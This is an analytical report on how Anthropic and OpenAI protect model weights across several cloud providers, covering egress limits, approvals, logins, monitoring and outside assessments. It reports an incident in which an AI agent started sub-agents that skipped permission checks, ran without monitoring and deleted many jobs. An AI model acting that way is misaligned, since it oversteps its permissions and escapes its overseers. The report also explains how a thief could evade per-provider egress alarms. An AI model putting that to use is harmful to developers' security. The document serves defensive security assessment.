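On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every customer in response to a US government order, a shutdown that no cloud provider could have forced alone. The Commerce Department had told it to suspend access by any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order didn't cover American customers, but Anthropic shut them out too, to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and suggested that AI companies consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

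Adding providers would not have helped, because the order applied to the models. Anthropic still had all its computing but couldn't use it to sell its best products. A foreign provider probably wouldn't have helped either, since Anthropic is an American company and the government wanted to exclude users abroad. The government cited national security, though *Is Trump using national security as excuse to punish Anthropic?* (Combs, 2026) raised the possibility that this was a pretext. In either case, the pressure came from outside the market for computing.

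Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the court case. In August, a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a split panel of appeals judges let the designation stand, and Anthropic has since asked all of that court's judges to rehear the case.

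Anthropic could have lost its computing power in the dispute, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all sell to the US military and might have dropped a customer that the military had labeled a risk. They don't seem to have dropped it. In the three months after Trump's announcement, Google and Amazon agreed to buy billions of dollars of Anthropic's shares, and SpaceX signed its first contract with the company. The providers' losses were probably limited to defense work, since they could hardly sell Claude to the department that had labeled Anthropic a risk.

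Having several suppliers would have helped Anthropic if just one of them had given in to the government. A developer that loses a supplier of 25 percent of its computing, and takes six months to replace it, loses the equivalent of 1.5 months of its total computing. But if the government had pressed four such suppliers into leaving together, Anthropic would have had to replace all its computing at once. If that took a year, it would have lost 12 months of computing, as much as if it had relied on one supplier.

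A board should therefore ask which customers, regulators and governments its suppliers depend on too heavily to risk offending. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute may lead its customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, and changing cloud providers would not solve that problem.

### Whether long commitments undo the benefit

A critic could say that Anthropic has replaced dependence on a few suppliers with debts to many. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue, but its customers can often leave with little notice. In its prospectus, quoted by Kahn, Anthropic says that to meet the commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

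If that growth stalls, Anthropic will have to ask its suppliers to reduce or postpone payments. A supplier could ask for something in return, such as a license to the models or the removal of a costly security requirement, and Anthropic would find it hard to refuse while in financial trouble.

This is a good argument against committing to buy too much computing capacity, but a weaker one against using several suppliers. Anthropic would owe as much if it had bought the same capacity from one company, and that company could then dictate the terms of any rescue. If Anthropic has several large creditors, none can dictate the terms alone, although each can hold out for a better deal than the others get.

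Spreading commitments across suppliers can also make the uncommitted part more useful as leverage. Suppose a developer needs 100 units of computing and has committed to buy 90. If one supplier provides all 100, the developer can punish it only by doing without the last 10, which costs the supplier a tenth of the business. If the developer has instead committed 30 units to each of three suppliers and buys the last 10 from one of them, it can move those 10 to a competitor. It still gets all 100 units, while the original supplier loses a quarter of its business with the developer.

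Long contracts also protect the developer. The minimum payments that tie Anthropic to Google, Amazon and Microsoft come with capacity it can plan around, whereas either side can end the SpaceX contract. Ideally, only the developer could end a contract, but suppliers will charge heavily for that right during a shortage.

The developer can more cheaply stagger the end dates of its contracts. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Microsoft both end in mid-2033. If chips are plentiful that summer, Anthropic can use each company's offer to negotiate better terms with the other, but if chips are scarce, it will have to renew two of its largest contracts while its bargaining position is weak.

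### Whether some supplier power is a useful check

Leverage over a developer may also be useful. If a developer builds something dangerous, a supplier that can switch off the machines may be able to stop it faster than a court or a regulator. Musk has made a version of this case, writing in posts that Willison quotes that SpaceX will rent computing to AI companies that take proper care to make their technology benefit humanity. He had spent time with senior Anthropic staff before agreeing to the lease, and reported being impressed. On this view, making a developer completely independent of its suppliers removes an outside check on it.

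The argument has some force, especially in an emergency. If a model were attacking other companies' systems from a provider's data center, few people would want the provider to wait 90 days. Using several providers would weaken this check, because if one refused the developer, the developer could run the same model at another.

However, suppliers are badly placed to act as a general check on developers. They make more money when developers use more computing, so they have a reason to overlook problems. A supplier that also competes with the developer may have a reason to invent them. Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harming humanity, and called this "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic. SpaceX's AI business is also not an obvious judge of other developers. In early 2026, its Grok chatbot produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women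 in nine days, according to Euronews (2026), and regulators on three continents opened investigations.

The US government's actions against Anthropic may have been no fairer, but Anthropic could at least challenge the Pentagon's designation in court. SpaceX can cancel with proper notice without giving a reason that a court could examine.

A developer that wants its suppliers to act as a check could define their power to suspend a model much more narrowly in its contracts. Every provider would have the same right to suspend a model immediately, but only in listed emergencies, such as an attack under way from the provider's machines. An outside body with no competing product would then review the decision within days. The developer couldn't escape the clause by moving the model to another provider, and a provider that competes with the developer couldn't use it to take the machines for itself.

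## Checking the protections that Anthropic and OpenAI run across providers

A contract can limit what a provider may do with its machines, but it can't stop a thief who breaks into them. To guard against theft, a developer needs protections that work at every site holding its weights. Anthropic has published a list of ten such protections. OpenAI's most detailed account of its own dates from 2024, when Azure was its only cloud, so outsiders have much less evidence for assessing OpenAI's protections.

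### The ten controls on Anthropic's list

Anthropic calls its current standard of protection ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. This is the company's own standard, separate from RAND's similarly named SL3. Anthropic listed ten of its controls in the weight-security appendix of its February 2026 Risk Report, a regular public assessment of the dangers from its models. The list is partial, since Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentioned more than 100 controls in May 2025.

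| Control | What it does | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Cap how fast data can leave sensitive systems | Networks |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights | Anthropic's staff |
| Approved-software list | Blocks any program not on the list | Employees' devices |
| Hardware keys | Defeat fake login pages | Employees' logins |
| Device authorization | Lets only approved company devices reach systems with weights | Employees' devices |
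| Storage limits | Stop anyone saving weights outside the protected area | Cloud accounts |
| Hourly re-authentication | Makes people with powerful accounts log in again every hour | Employees' logins |
| Network separation | Keeps an intruder in one system from reaching another | Networks |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and looks for unusual patterns | Logs |
| Network source rules | Reject sensitive requests from unapproved networks | Employees' logins |

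Six of the ten protections deal with Anthropic's own staff, their devices or their logins. They help against criminals who trick or hack an employee, but do little against a cloud provider's technician who can open the server.

The August 2026 edition has the same ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is. But Anthropic removed caveats about six of them from the public version, without identifying which six. In February, only the entry on two-party approval had a note about removed text. Anthropic may have found more exceptions to its controls since then, or it may have described the same exceptions more fully and so removed more text. Either way, outsiders know that most of the ten controls have limits, but not how serious they are.

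### How an egress limit slows a thief

An egress limit relies on the weights being very large. A thief could copy one terabyte (8 trillion bits) in 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but would need 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so stealing them would take longer.

A developer can lose much of this protection by giving each provider its own limit. If four providers each allow 1 megabit per second, a thief with access to all four can take a different quarter of the file from each and have the whole terabyte in 23 days. If the developer applies a single limit of 1 megabit per second to all four combined, the theft takes 93 days again.

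The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft before it finishes. Suppose the developer's security team has a 10 percent chance of noticing it each day.

| Limit | Time to copy one terabyte | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second in total | 22 hours | 9% |
| 1 megabit per second at each of four providers | 23 days | 91% |
| 1 megabit per second in total | 93 days | More than 99.9% |

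This may understate the protection that four separate limits give, because a thief who works at four providers could set off an alarm at any of them. But many alarms go off only when the amount of data passes a threshold. If each provider's alarm is set at 300 gigabytes, a thief who takes the whole terabyte from one provider sets it off on day 28, while a thief who takes 250 gigabytes from each of four providers never does. The developer would catch the second thief only by adding up the traffic from all its providers.

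The thief can also shrink the file. If each weight takes up two bytes, rounding it to half a byte makes the file a quarter of the size, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. The thief would then need 23 days at one provider with a limit of 1 megabit per second, or less than six days at four providers with separate limits of the same size.

A site that answers customers' questions can't have a very low limit on its total traffic. If it produces a million tokens per second, at about four bytes each, the answers alone need 32 megabits per second. A thief who could disguise stolen data as answers would need 289 days to take a terabyte using 1 percent of that traffic, or less than three days using all of it. A research site has no customers, so it can have a much stricter limit, which is a reason to keep unreleased models away from sites that serve the public.

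The developer also has to deliver new models to its providers. Delivering a three-terabyte model at 1 megabit per second would take about nine months, so the developer needs a faster route that bypasses the ordinary limit. Each added provider needs such a route, and the limit would barely slow a thief who could misuse it.

Anthropic called its egress limits "preliminary" in its full May 2025 report on ASL-3. It expected to lower them until even a thief with considerable control of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. It also said that setting limits had forced it to learn where its data was going. The company sensibly doesn't publish the limits, but it also doesn't disclose whether it counts data leaving all its providers together, and a board member should ask for both.

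A network limit does nothing about a person who walks out with a disk. Encryption has to deal with that.

### Two-party approval and safer logins

Under Anthropic's two-party rule, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

Suppose 100 employees can ask for access, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of their account to an attacker in a given year. If one account is enough to reach the weights, the attacker has a 9.5 percent chance of succeeding. If the attacker needs two accounts, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. But this assumes approvers examine every request. If they approve a fifth of the false ones, the chance rises to a little over 2 percent.

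Anthropic has seen people become careless about approvals in another setting. Its coding assistant, Claude Code, usually asks employees before it runs unfamiliar commands. Anthropic found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a malicious command look relevant, probably because employees see so few malicious commands. Requests for weights should be rarer than coding commands, so approvers may take more care. An assessor could test this by sending them false requests.

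Hardware keys protect the login. The website sends the key a random number, and the key signs it together with the site's address. A fake login page has a different address, so a signature made there doesn't work on the real site. This stops most phishing, but an attacker can still steal a session after the employee logs in, as attackers did to Okta customers.

Three more of Anthropic's controls make a stolen session less useful. Powerful cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Systems containing weights accept logins only from approved company devices, and they refuse sensitive requests from networks that Anthropic hasn't approved. An attacker who copies a session to another computer should therefore get nothing. An attacker who controls the employee's own laptop has a better chance, but could take only 45 gigabytes in an hour at 100 megabits per second, and would then have to wait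 for the employee to log in again.

Some of these controls have to work through each provider's account system. The big clouds let customers set detailed rules about who can log in, from where and for how long. Smaller providers may offer fewer options. Anthropic would then have to build the missing rules itself or accept weaker controls there.

### Software lists, storage limits and separate networks

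An approved-software list lets a computer run only programs the company has approved, whereas the usual approach to malware is to look for programs known to be bad. Anthropic said in 2025 that its list and detection software block "less sophisticated malware" on its devices. A skilled attacker may misuse a program already on the list or tamper with an update to one. The list applies to employees' devices, so it doesn't restrict what a provider's administrators run on the servers.

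Storage limits are rules in a cloud account that block saving weights outside a protected area. They would stop an engineer from copying a model to an unprotected folder, whether out of malice or to save time. The rules are written differently on each cloud, so a developer with four clouds has to write and maintain four versions. A mistake in one could expose the weights on that cloud while the other three look fine.

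Network separation keeps an intruder who gets into, say, a test server from reaching the machines that hold the weights. In some cases, Anthropic runs automatic tests to check that two machines can't send each other traffic if they shouldn't be able to. A developer could run the same tests at every provider after each change. Such a test might have caught Irregular's misconfiguration.

### Central monitoring and what it missed

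Anthropic collects security logs from across its infrastructure and uses software to look for unusual patterns. For a developer with several providers, this may be the most important control on the list, because a thief who takes a little from each provider may not look suspicious to any of them. It works only if every provider supplies detailed logs quickly and the developer can trust them.

The August report describes an access problem that Anthropic's monitoring apparently didn't catch. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including the powerful Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks and gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two of those weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip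 in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

The contractors could use the models but did not get any weights. If Anthropic took the same two weeks to notice a theft of weights, a thief could take 15 terabytes under an egress limit of 100 megabits per second, but only 0.15 terabytes under a limit of 1 megabit per second. Probably only the stricter limit would save the model.

ai.rud.is describes a second case, this time on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task there. Outdated instructions led it to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and neither they nor the employee's own use of AI were under monitoring. One of these agents deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. The company thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added blocks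 that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring of AI use still doesn't cover every employee or all activity on such clusters.

That monitoring covers AI agents and is separate from the security team's monitoring of the servers, so the incident doesn't prove that a human thief would go undetected. But an agent with wide access to a sensitive cluster is a kind of insider, and it could make theft easier.

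### What Anthropic requires of its providers

In 2025, Jason Clinton assured readers under *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic's protections cover every cloud. Anthropic's documents explain part of the basis for that assurance.

In its May 2025 report, Anthropic said that partners hosting its models must have "equivalent security controls". It listed multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, role-based access, file integrity checks, logical separation, protection against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval for access to deployed models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, updated in July 2026, adds that contracts require companies hosting its data or infrastructure to keep a documented security program, undergo independent audits and hold recognized certifications.

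These requirements are useful, and the one about insiders addresses part of Habryka's worry about providers' staff. But "equivalent" leaves room for judgment. The list for partners doesn't mention egress limits, hourly re-authentication or limits on where partners can store weights, though it isn't complete, so partners may have to apply these controls anyway. Of these, egress limits matter most, because an administrator at a provider might be able to copy weights to another account in the same cloud without using any connection that Anthropic limits.

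The August 2026 Risk Report is less reassuring than Clinton was. As ai.rud.is summarizes it, Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder for three reasons. Its attack surface grows as it adds computing from providers whose security varies in maturity. Models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic closes other ways of misusing or copying its models, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

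Anthropic therefore accepts the attack-surface objection for at least some of the providers it has been adding. It has little commercial reason to exaggerate this problem, although companies sometimes list more risks than they need to so that they can't be blamed later. Clinton could still be right that Anthropic's own controls are the same everywhere, because Anthropic can run identical software at two sites even if one has better guards and more careful administrators.

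The August report covers events only up to July 15, according to a detailed review, *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Anthropic was still signing deals with SpaceX in October. An assessor should therefore ask which of the ten controls were working at each new site before Anthropic loaded any weights there, and who checked that they were working.

Anthropic had 5.2 percent of its employees in security and related jobs in May 2025, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it expected to need. Since then it has added Azure, SpaceX and several smaller companies as providers. A current percentage, with the number of people assigned to each provider, would help show whether the security team has kept up.

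### Attackers that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop

ASL-3 is meant to protect weights from most attackers who don't work for a government. Anthropic doesn't intend it to stop government programs that target the company specifically, roughly ten other groups with comparable resources, or the sophisticated insiders that Habryka and Karnofsky argued about.

The last exclusion makes Anthropic's ASL-3 promise narrower than RAND's SL3, which covers disgruntled employees. An angry Anthropic engineer who works every day on systems that process weights would probably count under SL3 but falls outside ASL-3. Anthropic may well stop this engineer anyway, since two-party approval exists for exactly this purpose.

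In February, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more security investment "than what we've currently achieved". In August, according to ai.rud.is, it said that no frontier developer could do so yet. By April 2026 it had started two ambitious research projects, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its goals. Anthropic removed some details from the public version, but the board gets the full text, so directors can check parts of the plans that customers can't see.

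Anthropic also tries to avoid hiring spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and that it has warned in its prospectus that people have applied for jobs there under false identities. None of this vetting covers a provider's technicians, so Anthropic has to rely on each provider's own checks.

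### What OpenAI has disclosed since leaving Azure

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (June 2024) is still its fullest public description of these protections. It covers the computers OpenAI uses for research, not those that serve customers. The system ran on Azure and used Kubernetes, a program that manages work across many machines, according to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* (2024).

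Several of OpenAI's measures resemble Anthropic's. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* lists private network links, restrictions on outgoing traffic, detection measures that OpenAI kept secret, and a requirement that more than one person approve access to unreleased weights. An internal system called AccessManager gave employees only the access they needed, for a limited time. Changes to the infrastructure also needed more than one approval.

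"Restrictions" on outgoing traffic could mean a speed limit like Anthropic's or a list of permitted destinations. A list stops a thief from sending data to an unlisted address, but it doesn't slow down a thief who has taken over a permitted one. A developer with several providers needs to be especially careful with such a list, because each cloud has to reach some of the others.

The 2024 description is now mostly out of date, because OpenAI has since added Amazon, Oracle, Google and smaller suppliers. Its later statements are more general. In a May 2025 paper on its plans to build data centers with foreign governments, OpenAI said that one security framework governs every model deployment and covers information security, governance and physical infrastructure. This is OpenAI's closest equivalent to Clinton's assurance, but it came six months before the Amazon contract and doesn't explain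 how OpenAI checks that a provider complies.

How OpenAI's engineers log in is an important gap. The 2024 design included identity management on Azure, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have explained publicly how that works now that it uses other clouds. The answer affects how much its providers have in common:

- If engineers still log in to everything through Microsoft, a failure like the one in 2023 could let an attacker into machines at Amazon and Oracle too.
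- If OpenAI runs its own login system for all its clouds, it depends less on Microsoft, but a break-in at OpenAI could expose every provider at once.
- If each cloud has a separate login, one break-in does less damage, but OpenAI has more accounts to manage and is more likely to forget one.

The middle option seems the most practical for a company with as many providers as OpenAI, as long as it protects the login system at least as well as the weights. A regulator could ask OpenAI which option it uses.

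An older OpenAI statement makes it more likely that Microsoft has had its own copies of OpenAI's weights, although it doesn't establish what Microsoft holds today. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI naming "our technology partner Microsoft" and then saying that third parties get access to its most capable models through an API, so that the weights "remain controlled". OpenAI seems to have treated Microsoft differently from those third parties.

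OpenAI made larger changes in 2026, mostly because of what its models could do. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of how models reason and use tools. These measures are mainly meant to contain the models. They could also help prevent theft if a model tried to copy itself or an attacker used one to look for a way in, but they would do little to stop a dishonest technician.

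OpenAI has also strengthened security at its offices. Constantin describes turnstiles, screened-off areas, and separate zones for private and public meeting rooms. The company has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI agent runs its corporate security. Office security protects staff and conversations, but it doesn't protect the weights that customers use, which are in providers' data centers.

Even so, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI. This is good evidence that an attacker can get past some of OpenAI's defenses without a government's resources, but it isn't evidence that Hacktron could have taken the weights, which should be behind several more layers of defense.

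OpenAI's legally required disclosures may be the best place to look for more information. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explained when it released its own. Anthropic's framework covers how it protects model weights. An assessor should compare OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's and check whether each promise applies at every cloud provider or only at some.

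### Whether the newest models are at fewer providers

If every provider is equally secure, keeping a new model at two providers instead of four would nearly halve the risk that someone steals it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to limit its widely sold models in this way.

Anthropic's February report lists where customers could use each model. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best released model at the time, was available through all three big clouds (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) and Anthropic's own service. So was the much less capable Haiku 4.5, which doesn't require ASL-3 protection.

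| Model | Where customers could use it in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic's own service |
| Customized models | Anthropic's own service and Amazon |
| Claude Gov, for national security customers | Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds |
| Internal models | Nowhere outside Anthropic |

The inventory covers sales channels, so it doesn't show whose machines the models run on. "Internal" means that outsiders can't use a model, but Anthropic may still train and run it on computers rented from several providers.

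Anthropic has since restricted who can use some models, but this gives limited protection against theft. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation because it is so good at hacking. According to ai.rud.is, Fable 5, which the public can use, has the same weights with additional filters around them. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights could run them without the filters and would have Mythos 5. If Anthropic sells Fable 5 through all three big clouds, as it did Opus 4.6, then the weights of its invitation-only model are probably in all three as well.

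Anthropic can more easily limit copies of a model it doesn't plan to sell. The August report describes an internal model, Model 2, as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. thezvi thought it would be "extremely bad" if somebody stole Model 2, and criticized Anthropic for protecting it only to ASL-3. Since no customer needs the model, Anthropic could keep it at a single well-defended research site with a very low egress limit. There is no public information on whether it does.

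OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gives it part of this protection, because new products normally ship on Azure before they reach other clouds. But a short delay helps only a little. Suppose a model is worth stealing for six months, and each of four providers has a 2 percent chance per year of losing it. If all four get it at once, the chance of theft is 3.9 percent. If two of them get it two months late, the chance is 3.3 percent. If those two never get it, the chance is 2.0 percent.

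### The assessments reported in December 2026

On December 4, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other governments. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level at which a developer should be able to keep out organized criminals but not a capable government.

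Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the paper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought that the companies could do much more to protect themselves and that the government should require it.

Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a serious limitation because outside reviewers can't measure an egress limit, read the logs or find out how often an approver refuses a request. They could have missed strong defenses as well as weaknesses, including whatever is in the six caveats that Anthropic removed from its August report.

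The rating is still plausible because it's close to what Anthropic has said about itself. The company doesn't claim to stop governments that target it, and it excludes insiders from the threats it claims to stop, which leaves it slightly short of SL3 on paper. But Reuters couldn't verify the newspaper's report, and anonymous sources can't settle whether a company is at a level or just below it. OpenAI has no comparable public statement to check the rating against.

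The rating also can't show whether using several providers made either company less secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out that it applies to the developers as a whole, so a company could be below SL3 because of one weak provider or because of its own offices. SL3 also covers the supply chain, so a review with proper access would have to rate each provider separately. Those ratings would be far more useful to a board than a single number.

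### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic has undergone more independent checks than the December dispute might suggest, but none of the published ones resolves the question about providers. It holds several certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. Such audits can catch a control that is documented but not used. They don't usually involve a skilled team spending months trying to steal a model, and each covers only the systems that the company and its auditor agree to include.

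Anthropic has also hired outside experts to audit the design of its ASL-3 controls and to try to break in. It said in its May 2025 report that earlier audits had led to important suggestions and that it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It didn't publish the experts' findings.

Reviews of the Risk Reports have covered other subjects. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion in the February report's section on automated research. METR also saw material that wasn't public, so its review shows that outsiders can review such a report critically without publishing its secrets. Outsiders could do the same for the weight-security appendix.

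The trust that can elect most of Anthropic's directors has been able to request an outside review since Anthropic changed its policy in April 2026. It hadn't done so for the August report, according to thezvi. Reviewers who can read the removed caveats and test every provider could answer most of the questions in the last column below.

| Subject | Anthropic discloses | OpenAI discloses | Independently checked | Unknown |
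|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egress | Speed limits on data leaving sensitive systems | Restrictions on outgoing traffic, in 2024 | No published test | The limits, and whether either company counts its providers together |
| Access to weights | A second employee must approve; access expires | More than one approver and temporary access, in 2024 | Anthropic's audits may cover part of this; no published test of approvers | How often approvers refuse, and what a provider's staff can reach without asking |
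| Logins | Hardware keys, approved devices, hourly re-authentication and network rules | Identity management on Azure, in 2024 | Anthropic's certifications may cover part of this | Whether one login system reaches every provider |
| Monitoring | Central logs with automatic alerts | Undisclosed detection measures in 2024; wider monitoring of models in 2026 | No published test across providers | Which providers supply full logs, and how fast |
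| Controls at providers | "Equivalent" controls, audits and certifications | One framework for every deployment, in 2025 | Providers' own audits; no published comparison | Which sites have exceptions |
| Location of the newest models | Sales channels in February 2026; Model 2 is internal | Products normally ship first on Azure | Nothing published | Which providers hold unreleased models |
| Overall protection | Meant to stop most attackers who don't work for governments | No comparable statement | Reportedly at or just below SL3; Anthropic says the reviewers lacked internal access | What a review with full access would find at each provider |
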